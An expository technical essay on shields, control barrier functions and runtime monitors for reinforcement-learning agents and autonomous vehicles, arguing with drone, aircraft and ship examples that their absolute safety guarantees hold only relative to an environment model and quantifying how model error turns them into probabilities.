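# Shields and Runtime Enforcement: Absolute Guarantees That Depend on an Uncertain Model

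## What shields, barrier functions and runtime monitors promise

Runtime enforcement checks an autonomous system's actions while it operates and stops or changes those that would break a rule. Engineers use it when they cannot verify the decision-maker itself, for instance because it is a large neural network. They place a smaller component between the decision and its execution, and prove properties of that component instead. Shields come from formal verification and suit systems that choose among separate actions, such as "turn left" or "wait". Control barrier functions come from control theory and limit continuous inputs such as thrust. Runtime monitors come largely from computer security, where they check a running program and halt it before it breaches a policy.

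Designers of shields, barrier functions and runtime monitors often promise that the system will never break the rule, and they support this promise with a proof. The proof relies on assumptions about how the world responds to actions. The formal statement of these assumptions is called the environment model, which is separate from the AI model being restricted.

### A drone and a no-fly zone

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains shielding with a drone that delivers packages between buildings in windy weather. The version here is simplified and replaces the buildings with a no-fly zone. The map is a grid with columns numbered from west to east, and the no-fly zone begins at column 5. In each step the drone moves one cell north, east, south or west. A gust then has a 5 per cent chance of carrying it one more cell to the east. The article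 uses the same probability for wind in one of its simulations.

This description is a Markov decision process, the standard environment model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It consists of states (the cells), an initial state (the depot), actions (the four directions) and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In column 4, for example, the action "north" moves the drone one cell north with probability 0.95 and into the no-fly zone with probability 0.05. Anything the designer left out, such as a gust that carries the drone two cells, has probability zero in the model.

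A designer can also drop the probabilities and keep only the list of possible next states. This treats the wind as an opponent that can pick any state on the list. One practical reason to do this, according to Könighofer and colleagues, is that there may be too little data to estimate the probabilities.

A rule is a safety property if every violation of it happens by some finite point in time, after which nothing can undo the violation. "Never enter the no-fly zone" is a safety property because once the drone has crossed the boundary, nothing it does later makes the flight compliant. Safety properties can involve memory and time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". "The package must arrive within 30 minutes" is also a safety property, because any breach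 is certain by minute 30. Computer scientists call "the package must arrive eventually" a liveness property, because however long the drone has been circling, it might still deliver.

### Shields

A shield reads the current state and permits only actions that, according to the environment model, leave the drone able to keep the rule forever. Designers find these actions by working backwards from the forbidden states. In column 4 the drone may only go west, since any other move could end in the zone. In column 3 it may also go north or south, but not east, because an eastward move followed by a gust would take it to column 5. In column 2 it may go in any direction.

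The calculation has to look further ahead when the system has momentum. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before it reaches the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield (Alshiekh and colleagues call it "preemptive") gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield ("post-posed") checks the agent's chosen action and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one. If the agent ranks several actions, the post-shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shields are easier to attach and work even with an agent that has finished training, but they can slow learning by replacing the agent's choices.

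Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that the agent never breaks the rule in any environment that conforms to the model. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, the action would have a non-zero probability of breaking the rule.

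Both results apply to the agent and shield together. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, some with a shield and some without, and compared the final policies. In most experiments, the policies trained with a shield behaved less safely than those trained without one. An agent that never experiences the consequences of a bad move may not learn to avoid it, so the shield has to stay on after training.

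Designers also specify a fallback, such as braking or landing, in case the system reaches a state with no permitted action. A shield with an absolute guarantee never needs the fallback if the environment model is right and the drone starts in a safe cell.

### Control barrier functions

A real drone moves continuously, and control engineers describe its motion with an equation of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u is the control input, f is the motion without any input and g is the effect of the input. This equation is the environment model. A control barrier function h assigns each state a number, which is non-negative where the system is safe and negative where it is not. For the drone, h can be the distance in metres to the edge of the no-fly zone.

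Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: a system stays in the safe set exactly when h is not decreasing at the boundary. The modern condition applies everywhere in the set and reads

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, and the permitted rate shrinks to nothing as h approaches zero. Take α(h) = 0.5h per second, and suppose that the controller sets the drone's velocity directly. At 100 metres from the zone the drone may close in at up to 50 metres per second, at 10 metres at up to 5, and at the edge not at all. The condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−0.5t), which stays positive for ever if it starts positive.

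In use, the condition becomes a filter. At each moment, the filter takes the state and the ordinary controller's requested input, and solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest input that satisfies the inequality. If the requested input already satisfies it, the filter leaves it unchanged. Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying the condition keeps the system in the safe set. They also prove a converse for closed and bounded sets, so for those sets the condition is no stricter than safety requires.

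The filter calculates dh/dt from f and g, however, and a wind that is missing from f is missing from the inequality as well. Ames and colleagues note in a remark after their theorem that "noise and modeling errors might force the system to leave this set", and add that controllers of this type will then drive it back. That is a useful property for a robot arm that strays a little. It helps less with a no-fly zone, where the entry is itself the breach. (Extensions of the theory treat disturbances explicitly.)

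Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a barrier-function filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet to enforce limits on altitude, acceleration and position, including a geofence like the drone's. The filter needs a dynamical model of the aircraft, a safety function h and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight. It continually uses the model to predict whether the aircraft would stay within limits throughout the backup manoeuvre if it began now. As the margin shrinks, the filter blends the pilot's command with the backup command, using a weight between 0 (the pilot has full control) and 1 (the backup has full control).

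The limits held over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is good evidence that the filter works on real hardware, but weak evidence that the limits will never be broken. If the scenarios count as independent trials with equal chances of failure, fourteen successes rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Any stronger guarantee comes from the theorem, which depends on the model.

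### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor observes each step of a running system and checks the history so far against a specification. Some monitors only report violations, but enforcement requires a monitor that prevents them. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the system. One example is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it halts the program at any attempt to send in the second state.

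Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes only the current run, so each run must satisfy or violate the policy on its own. This excludes some rules about information flow, which depend on how a variable behaves across many possible runs. The run might also end at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a beginning that violates the policy, even if later steps could correct it. Finally, the monitor must reject any violating run after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these three requirements are safety properties.

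Five years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that the limit depends on the monitor's powers. They modelled monitors that can suppress some of the target's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the target continues as if they had been accepted, then release them once the series turns out to be legal, much as a database commits a transaction only when it is complete. These monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some rules that are not safety properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

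Ligatti and colleagues require any enforcer to be sound, meaning that its output obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that behaviour that was already legal keeps its effect. They also note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the reply and then take the e-mail back. Nor can a monitor hold back a hundred metres of a drone's flight while waiting for approval. Editing therefore adds a good deal for software but little for a drone's movements.

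Physical systems raise a second difficulty, which Schneider had already noticed. Some safety properties are unenforceable. His example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds, which a monitor cannot enforce by halting the program because time keeps passing. The drone's 30-minute deadline is unenforceable for the same reason. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating actions that the monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. The monitor can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login. It cannot enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because the violation occurs on a clock tick, which the monitor cannot prevent.

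A gust of wind is also an event that a monitor can only observe. By the definition of Basin and colleagues, no monitor can therefore enforce exactly the rule "never enter the no-fly zone" on a drone that the wind can push across the boundary. It can enforce the stricter rule "never make a move after which a gust could carry the drone in". Schneider points out that such substitutes also forbid behaviour that would have been harmless. Writing the stricter rule also requires someone to state how far a gust can carry the drone. Schneider's monitors by definition have no information about future steps, whereas a shield gets that information from its environment model.

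### The two guarantees as formulas

Let M be the environment model with the enforcement in place, Z the no-fly zone, and s₀, s₁, s₂, … the states the drone passes through.

| Absolute guarantee | Chance constraint |
|---|---|
| For every behaviour that M allows, and every step t: sₜ ∉ Z | Pr_M(sₜ ∈ Z for some t ≤ H) ≤ δ |

In the chance constraint, H is the horizon, the number of steps over which violations count, and δ is the probability budget. The absolute guarantee depends only on which transitions M allows, while the chance constraint also depends on their probabilities. The chance constraint needs a horizon because a small risk that recurs at every step becomes a near certainty in the long run. For example, a drone that flies north along column 4 for 20 steps has a 64 per cent chance that a gust will push it into the zone.

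Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that work with a budget, δ. Such a shield permits an action if the lowest achievable probability of a breach over the next H steps, starting with that action, is at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and H = 20, it allows the drone in column 4 to move one step north, on the assumption that the drone then turns away. At the next step it repeats the calculation and allows the same move again. The drone can continue like this for the whole flight and reach the 64 per cent, a drawback that Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge. A threshold that a shield applies afresh at every step is therefore weaker than a chance constraint on the whole flight.

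Both formulas describe only the model M. To apply the absolute guarantee to a real flight, we must also assume that M allows everything that can happen to the real drone. This is an empirical claim about weather, maps, sensors and motors, which the proof does not establish.

Könighofer and colleagues, who design shields, list among the key insights of their article in *Communications of the ACM* that "The guarantees provided by the shield are always relative to the world model." A few pages later they write that an agent under an absolute shield "will never violate the critical specification, whether during training or deployment". The second statement is true only under the condition given in the first, but a reader who sees only the second cannot tell.

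The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues shows unusually clearly how the guarantee depends on the model. They compute the shield by solving a game between the system and its environment. If the environment does something the model rules out, they award the win to the system, because it "only needs to work correctly in environments that conform to the abstraction". In their worked example, they merge all such outcomes into one "paradise state" from which the system can no longer lose. If a gust carried the drone two cells, from column 3 into the no-fly zone, that flight would count as a success in the proof.

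## How model error turns an absolute guarantee into a probability

A gust that carries the drone two cells has probability zero in the environment model and some unknown probability in the air. A short derivation brings this unknown into the absolute guarantee. Let V be the event that the drone enters the no-fly zone within the horizon. Let C be the event that the model covers the flight: the shield reads the drone's position correctly at every step, every move ends in a state that the model lists as possible, and the map marks every forbidden cell. The shield's proof establishes that P(V | C) = 0. The law of total probability then gives

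P(V) = P(V | C)·P(C) + P(V | not C)·P(not C) = P(V | not C)·P(not C) ≤ P(not C).

The probability of a violation is therefore at most P(not C), the probability that the model fails to cover the flight. An absolute guarantee is a chance constraint with P(not C) as its budget, and nobody computed that probability.

Defenders and critics of absolute enforcement both have to accept this step, because it uses only the axioms of probability and the designer's own theorem. They can still disagree about P(not C). A designer who is certain that the model is complete sets it to zero, which restores the absolute guarantee.

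*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same equation to scientific assessments of catastrophes. A report's estimate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A claim of impossibility is the limiting case, since it sets the probability to zero only on the condition that the argument is sound. Doubt about an argument could lower a middling estimate as easily as raise it, an objection that Ord and colleagues address, but it can only raise an estimate of zero.

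They say an argument is sound if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. For a shield, the theory includes the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the calculations include the software that computes the shield. Software errors can go unnoticed for years. For example, a basic search routine in Java's standard library contained a bug for nine years that appeared only on very large lists. A full estimate of P(not C) would include errors in the theory and calculations as well as those in the environment model.

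*Probing the Improbable* took its main example from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to law. In its analysis, the upper bound on the collider's risk is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is flawed, perhaps one in ten or one in a hundred. Those figures are based partly on the rate of statistical errors in scientific journals, which is a poor guide to the chance of error in any particular shield's model. A better estimate has to start from the ways an environment model can be wrong.

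### Four kinds of model error

| Model error | Drone example | Absolute guarantee | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing transition | A gust can carry the drone two cells, and the model allows only one | Can fail | Can fail |
| Wrong probability | Gusts come in 10 per cent of steps, and the model assumes 5 | Holds | Can fail |
| Misread state | The drone is in column 4, and its sensors place it in column 3 | Can fail | Can fail |
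| Wrongly labelled state | The authorities have extended the zone to column 4, and the map still starts it at column 5 | Can fail | Can fail |

**Missing transitions.** An absolute shield relies entirely on its model's list of possible next states. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) proves that an agent behind its shield never violates the safety constraints, but its definitions require the safety model to contain a transition exactly when the real environment does. The model must even include transitions that can happen but have probability zero, which the paper distinguishes from transitions that cannot happen.

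The list must leave nothing out for the shield to be safe. Extra entries don't compromise safety, but each one makes the shield less permissive. Jin and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that can move at most one cell per step. By the third step it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of their grid.

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) acknowledges that a complete and accurate model is rarely available. Simulations tend to hide this problem. With the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single command generates the model from a simulated grid world, and the user need not write or inspect it. This works because the simulator already contains every transition that can occur in it. Someone modeling real wind has no such source, and the absence of safety violations in the simulator is no evidence that their model is complete.

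**Wrong probabilities** don't affect an absolute shield, because it uses only the list of possible outcomes, but they can cause a chance constraint to be violated. If gusts come in 10 per cent of steps instead of 5, the risk of the 20-step flight along column 4 rises from 64 to 88 per cent.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tested shields whose probabilities were estimated from samples. Shields that treated these estimates as exact often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Robust shields, which allow for a range around each estimate, met that level.

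A shield can apply a correct rule to the wrong state if it misreads the state it is in. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, added small random errors to the object positions read by a safety filter for simulated robot arms. The filter copies the simulator's state and simulates the robot's next movement. If it predicts a violation, such as pushing a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, it looks for a safer movement. A median position error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70 per cent of the filter's safety gain on one set of tasks and 34 per cent on another.

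Rare large errors did more harm than the median error indicates. A camera-based position reader had a median error of 0.56 millimetres on bystander objects, but one reading in ten was off by 3.4 millimetres or more. With this reader, the filter kept 6.5 percentage points less of its gain than with random errors of about the same median. This is a single-author study in simulation, and the filter offers no absolute guarantee, so the percentages will not apply to a drone. They do show that a little misreading can undo a filter whose predictions are otherwise exact.

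Some misreadings occur because the system compresses its observations. Many recent filters work on a latent state, a short numerical code that a neural network computes from camera images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can receive the same code. The filter has to treat such states alike, so it can reject every unsafe state only by also rejecting any safe state that shares a code with one.

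Even if the model predicts the drone's movements perfectly, the drone can still break the rule when the model labels a state wrongly. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield offers no protection against a state that the model wrongly marks as unproblematic. This error is hard for the system to detect when the rule is a legal one. A camera can show a building that is missing from the map, but flight data can't reveal an extension of a no-fly zone, because the extension exists only in an official notice.

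### How the risk grows with the horizon

Suppose the map and the position readings are right and only the transitions can be wrong. The usual measure of error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Let η be the largest such distance, over all states and actions, between the model's distribution for the next state and the true one.

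The next states that the model treats as impossible form one set of outcomes. The model gives this set probability zero, so in reality the drone lands in it with probability at most η at each step, whatever happened before. It stays out of the set for T steps with probability at least (1−η)^T, and by the shield's proof every such flight is safe. Therefore

P(V within T steps) ≤ 1 − (1−η)^T ≤ Tη.

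The simpler bound Tη adds up the risks of the single steps and is close to the exact one while Tη is small.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a more general result for Markov chains, which are Markov decision processes without a choice of actions. If two chains match up to an error ε at each step, the probabilities they give to any event over k steps differ by at most 1 − (1−ε)^k, and no smaller bound holds in general. The result extends to systems with choices if the match holds under every policy. So if the model's error is at most η at each step, a shield that keeps the risk over a flight of T steps to at most δ in the model keeps it to at most δ + 1 − (1−η)^T in reality. An absolute guarantee in the model has δ = 0, so it becomes a real risk of at most 1 − (1−η)^T.

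The bound is often far too pessimistic. If gusts come in 10 per cent of steps and the model assumes 5 per cent, then η is 0.05 and the bound over 20 steps is 64 per cent, even though this error cannot weaken an absolute shield's guarantee. For absolute shields, η is better defined as only the probability of landing in a state that the model rules out.

The bound also assumes the worst error at every step. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that bounds of this type approach 1 exponentially fast as the horizon grows, while the true difference is usually much smaller. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) proves a finer version, which counts each step's error only to the extent that the outcome is still undecided at that step. For the drone, it makes sense to count exposures, the steps at which a two-cell gust would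 carry it into the zone, and a flight that stays far from the boundary has none.

Confidence in the model also sets an upper bound on the risk, however long the horizon. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, takes up reliability researcher Bev Littlewood's idea that a program can be "possibly perfect" and that an assessor can assign a probability to its being imperfect. A perfect program never fails, so *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* suggests using this approach to assess the chance that a system runs for its whole lifetime without failure.

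The same reasoning applies to an environment model. Let q be the probability that two-cell gusts exist, and let p be their probability per exposure if they do. The risk of at least one such gust over T exposures is q·(1 − (1−p)^T). An engineer who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that such gusts exist should put the risk at no more than 10 per cent, even over a million exposures. This bound is useful only if the engineer has good grounds for the 10 per cent estimate.

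### A gust that nobody has seen

Suppose engineers record 20,000 northward moves in column 3 and never see a two-cell gust. This is a lot of data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew at most 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action, and they used a simulator.

If a two-cell gust has probability p, the chance of seeing none in 20,000 moves is (1−p)^20,000. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 6,700. Statisticians call this value the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one such gust in the record would have been more than 95 per cent. Substituting the limit for p in 1 − (1−p)^T gives an upper limit on the risk over T exposures.

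| Exposures | Risk at the 95 per cent limit | Risk by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 33% |

The middle column gives a ceiling on the risk, and the true risk may be zero. The right-hand column gives an estimate from Laplace's rule, which initially treats all values of p as equally likely. This assumption is pessimistic, since most engineers would think a tiny p more likely than a large one. Even so, 20,000 uneventful moves do not rule out a substantial risk over a drone's working life. The engineers would need about 300,000 uneventful moves to bring the ceiling for 1,000 exposures down to 1 per cent.

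The calculation also assumes that the engineers knew which transition to worry about. A grid of 50 cells with four actions has 50 × 4 × 50 = 10,000 conceivable transitions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues want their limits to hold for all transitions at once, so they divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among the transitions. With 20,000 samples for each state and action on this grid, their method gives an upper limit of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ on the probability of an unseen transition. At that probability, the risk over 1,000 exposures is 48 per cent.

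More data lowers the limit but never brings it to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remark that, without further assumptions, their confidence intervals cannot prove that a transition is absent, however many samples there are. For example, if a two-cell gust has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each move, 20,000 moves will include none 98 per cent of the time, and the record will then look the same as if such gusts were impossible. Samples also represent only the conditions in which engineers collected them. Summer test flights provide little information about winter storms, and a simulator whose programmers left out two-cell gusts will never produce one.

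A common solution is to assume that every transition that exists has a probability of at least p_min. The chance that n samples all miss an existing transition is then at most (1−p_min)^n. With p_min = 0.001 and 20,000 samples, this is about two in a billion. With p_min = 0.0001 it is 14 per cent, too high to rule the transition out with confidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a related test, which adds up the lower confidence limits on the probabilities of all observed next states. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another transition to exist.

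The assumption lets engineers conclude, with a stated confidence, that transitions they have not observed do not happen. They can then compute an absolute shield from the observed transitions and attach that confidence to it. But they cannot get p_min from the samples. Choosing p_min = 0.001 means claiming that no gust is rarer than one in a thousand, and rare gusts were the original concern. The assumption is reasonable for a card game or digital hardware, where the designer knows the mechanism that produces the outcomes, but much harder to defend for weather.

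### One error across a whole fleet

A delivery company will usually load the same environment model into all of its drones. Suppose it has 1,000 drones and a model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious gap. If each drone had its own model, with independent errors, about ten drones would have a gap, and the chance that all 1,000 did would be negligible. If the drones share one model, there is a 99 per cent chance that none has the gap and a 1 per cent chance that all do. Sharing a model therefore leaves the expected number of affected drones at ten but makes it much more likely that every drone is affected. Ord and colleagues mention a hardware example of a shared error, the floating-point error in Intel's Pentium processor, which affected 3 to 5 million chips in 1993.

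A fleet also accumulates exposures faster. At ten exposures per drone per day, 1,000 drones reach 10,000 exposures in one day, and the upper bound on the probability of at least one violation is then 78 per cent. But the fleet also gathers evidence faster, and a single recorded two-cell gust lets the company correct every drone's model. The number of violations before that correction depends on how quickly the company can recognise the first one and ground the other drones.

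Adding a second shield does not help if engineers compute it from the same model. Even separately built channels tend to fail together, so Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, warn against multiplying their failure probabilities. They make an exception when one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. An assessor may then multiply the complex channel's failure probability by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, which gives a conservative bound on the system's failure probability. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, extend this analysis to monitored architectures of a kind proposed for aircraft.

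An agent with a shield looks like such a system. If the agent attempts a violating move on 1 per cent of flights and the shield has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, multiplying the two gives a violation probability of one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than the bound from P(V) ≤ P(not C) alone. But the multiplication is valid only if the agent is no more likely to attempt a violation when the shield is flawed than when it is perfect. An agent trained with the shield active may well fail to meet this condition, because its habits depend on what the shield let through.

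### Optimisation towards wrongly permitted states

Maximising reward often leads an agent to the edge of what is allowed. In the wind simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, the agent without a shield learned the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent flew all the way round and earned a lower reward. If the model had left out the wind in the gap between the buildings, the same shield would have permitted the gap, and training would have led the agent into it. A wrongly permitted cell may lie on every flight path even if it makes up only 1 per cent of the map.

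Whether this happens depends on where the agent trains. If it trains in the real environment and loses reward for every collision, it can learn to avoid the gap even though the shield permits it. If it trains in a simulator built on the same faulty model, it never encounters the wind and has no incentive to avoid the gap.

A safety filter's computation can also favour model errors that make a state look safer than it is. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, study filters that rely on a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. Such a filter rates a state by the best future that the world model predicts the robot could reach from it. In their example, a simulated car must avoid two regions, and the training data contain no case of the car entering one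 of them. When the world model simulates the car driving into that region, the car in the prediction suddenly jumps to a safe position outside it. The filter takes the maximum over the available actions, so it selects this false escape and rates approaching the region as safe. Seo and colleagues report that this problem can make a filter miss even hazards that the training data contained. Jin and colleagues mention a similar weakness in Dyna-Q, a learning method that plans with a learned model and performs poorly when the model makes some actions look better than they are.

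In Bolla's experiments, when the robot's policy proposed an unsafe movement, the filter had to choose an alternative. With exact object positions, it chose a safe alternative every time one existed. With a median position error of 2.35 millimetres, it still recognised unsafe proposals well, but it chose a safe alternative only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for a random choice. One would expect this drop if the filter, in searching for the safest-looking option, tended to pick options that looked safe only because of the position errors, though Bolla did not set out to test that explanation.

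There is little experimental evidence on this second aggravating factor. *When World Models Lie* (2026) reports, from simulation and hardware, that a filter which adjusts to the world model's prediction errors is safer than existing methods. This confirms that the errors matter, but doesn't show that optimisation steers the agent towards them. All these results concern learned or simulated filters, not shields computed from an explicit list of transitions. A direct test would put a deliberate gap into a shield's model and compare how often a reward-maximising agent and a randomly acting one run into it. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

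The horizon bound holds for any agent if η is the largest model error over all states and actions. It does not hold if engineers estimate η as the average error over their test flights, because a trained agent may spend most of its time in the few places where the error is greatest.

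## The case for absolute enforcement

Designers of absolute shields accept that their guarantees depend on the environment model. They defend hard prohibitions by arguing that an agent should not be able to violate one in exchange for reward, and that worst-case reasoning needs no probabilities.

Many engineers enforce a rule by subtracting points from the agent's reward whenever it breaks the rule. The agent maximises expected reward, so it will risk breaking the rule when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. If a shortcut earns 10 points and entering the no-fly zone loses 1,000, the agent gains from any shortcut whose risk of entry is below 1 per cent. A penalty of a million points lowers this threshold to one in 100,000 but does not remove it.

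Very large penalties can also make the agent worse at its task. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated robot to visit several regions of a grid in a fixed order without crashing into walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The robot never reached the maximum reward when trained with large penalties and no shield, but it did so with a shield, without breaking any rules.

Krasowski and Althoff (2024) make the same point about ships in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*. A reward for obeying traffic rules cannot guarantee obedience, because the agent only maximises its total reward. They regard hard guarantees as necessary for tasks in the physical world.

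A shield keeps the rule out of the reward. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the shield enforces red lights and speed limits, while the learning algorithm learns to make the ride quick and smooth. The designer computes the shield from the rule and the environment model alone, so a later change to the reward cannot weaken it.

Second, an absolute guarantee depends only on which outcomes are possible, so it still holds if gusts become more or less frequent. This is most useful when the uncertainty comes from another agent. Nobody can give a reliable probability for a hostile pilot's next move, but the aircraft's top speed still limits where it can go.

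Könighofer and colleagues, who also build probabilistic shields, concede that the worst-case view may be too conservative because it treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. But they argue that absolute guarantees can be essential in some safety-critical applications.

### Computing a shield

A rule that depends on earlier steps illustrates the computation better than the plain no-fly rule. Suppose the drone must stay out of the zone, which begins at column 5, and may spend at most two steps in a row in column 4. As before, the drone moves one cell per step, and a gust may then carry it one more cell east.

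The designer first turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the drone's position at every step and stores only what it needs to check the rule. Here it counts the drone's consecutive steps in column 4. A third consecutive step there, or any step in the zone, puts the automaton into a "breach" state that it never leaves.

Next, the designer combines the automaton with the environment model, so that each state records the drone's position and the automaton's count. The rule does not depend on how far north the drone is, so the designer can ignore the rows. Könighofer and colleagues recommend leaving out features irrelevant to safety, because this can make a model much smaller. Six states remain: columns 1, 2 and 3, the first and second steps in column 4, and the breach.

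The designer then drops the 5 per cent probability and treats the wind as an adversary that decides after each move whether to blow. This creates a safety game, which the drone wins if it never reaches the breach state.

To solve the game, the designer works backwards from the breach. In each round, they mark as dangerous every state from which the wind can push the drone into the breach or an already marked state, whatever the drone does.

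| State | Outcomes of flying west | Outcomes of flying north or south | Outcomes of flying east | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 4, second step | Column 3 or breach | Breach | Breach | Dangerous (round 1) |
| Column 4, first step | Column 3, or column 4 for a second step | Column 4 for a second step, or breach | Breach | Dangerous (round 2) |
| Column 3 | Column 2 or 3 | Column 3, or column 4 for a first step | Column 4 for a first step, or breach | Safe, west only |
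| Column 2 | Column 1 or 2 | Column 2 or 3 | Column 3, or column 4 for a first step | Safe, any move except east |

In the first round, the designer marks the second step in column 4, because even if the drone flies west, a gust can return it to column 4 for a third step. In the second round, the designer marks the first step in column 4, because a gust can force the drone into the state just marked. The third round marks nothing new, because from column 3 the drone can fly west and end in column 2 or 3, both of which are unmarked, and from column 1 no move can take it past column 3. The computation has reached a fixed point, meaning that further rounds would change nothing.

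The shield permits exactly those moves that cannot end in a marked state. Every unmarked state has at least one such move, because otherwise the next round would have marked it. A drone that starts in an unmarked state therefore always has a permitted move and never has to leave the unmarked states, no matter how many steps it takes. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and transitions.

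The example also shows that worst-case reasoning can block actions that would rarely break the rule. The shield never lets the drone enter column 4, although the rule allows two steps there. A drone that entered and flew straight back west would break the rule only if two gusts came in a row, and the probability of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400.

On larger problems, the computation finds limits that would be easy to get wrong by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. After opening or closing the inlet valve, the controller must leave it in that position for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres,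 three seconds of inflow with no outflow would fill it. The designers did not need to know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent had to learn.

### Two drones

Könighofer and colleagues tested an absolute shield in a simulated grid with two drones. The learning agent flew one drone, which had to deliver a package without hitting a building or the other drone. The shield's model assumed that the other drone was trying to cause a collision. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. The researchers trained agents with and without a shield for about 120,000 steps and averaged the results over five runs.

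The shielded agent never collided, even early in training, and learned to deliver efficiently much faster than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent collided repeatedly, but eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. Könighofer and colleagues say the shielded agent learned faster because the shield took over the difficult task of avoiding the second drone.

This is evidence that an absolute prohibition need not reduce performance and can help the agent learn. In the same article's wind simulation, however, the zero-risk shield forced a long detour and lowered the reward. The second drone, though adversarial, could make only the moves that the model allowed, so a real drone that flew faster might still cause a collision.

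### Ships on the open sea

Krasowski and Althoff applied absolute enforcement to actual law, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS). These rules specify which of two ships on a collision course must give way. In a crossing or head-on encounter, a ship that must give way turns right. A ship with the right of way (the stand-on vessel) must keep its course and speed. If the other ship fails to act, the stand-on vessel must make a last-minute manoeuvre to minimise the risk of collision.

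They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. With the time limits they chose, the crossing rule has roughly this form:

G(crossing → F[0, 130 s](turn) ∧ F[60 s, 200 s](no collision course))

G means "at all times", and F means "at some point within the interval". Whenever a crossing encounter lasts long enough to require action, the ship must make its turn within 130 seconds and be off the collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds. Krasowski and Althoff also built a state machine that tracks which rule applies, and proved that it follows the formal rules and their order of priority.

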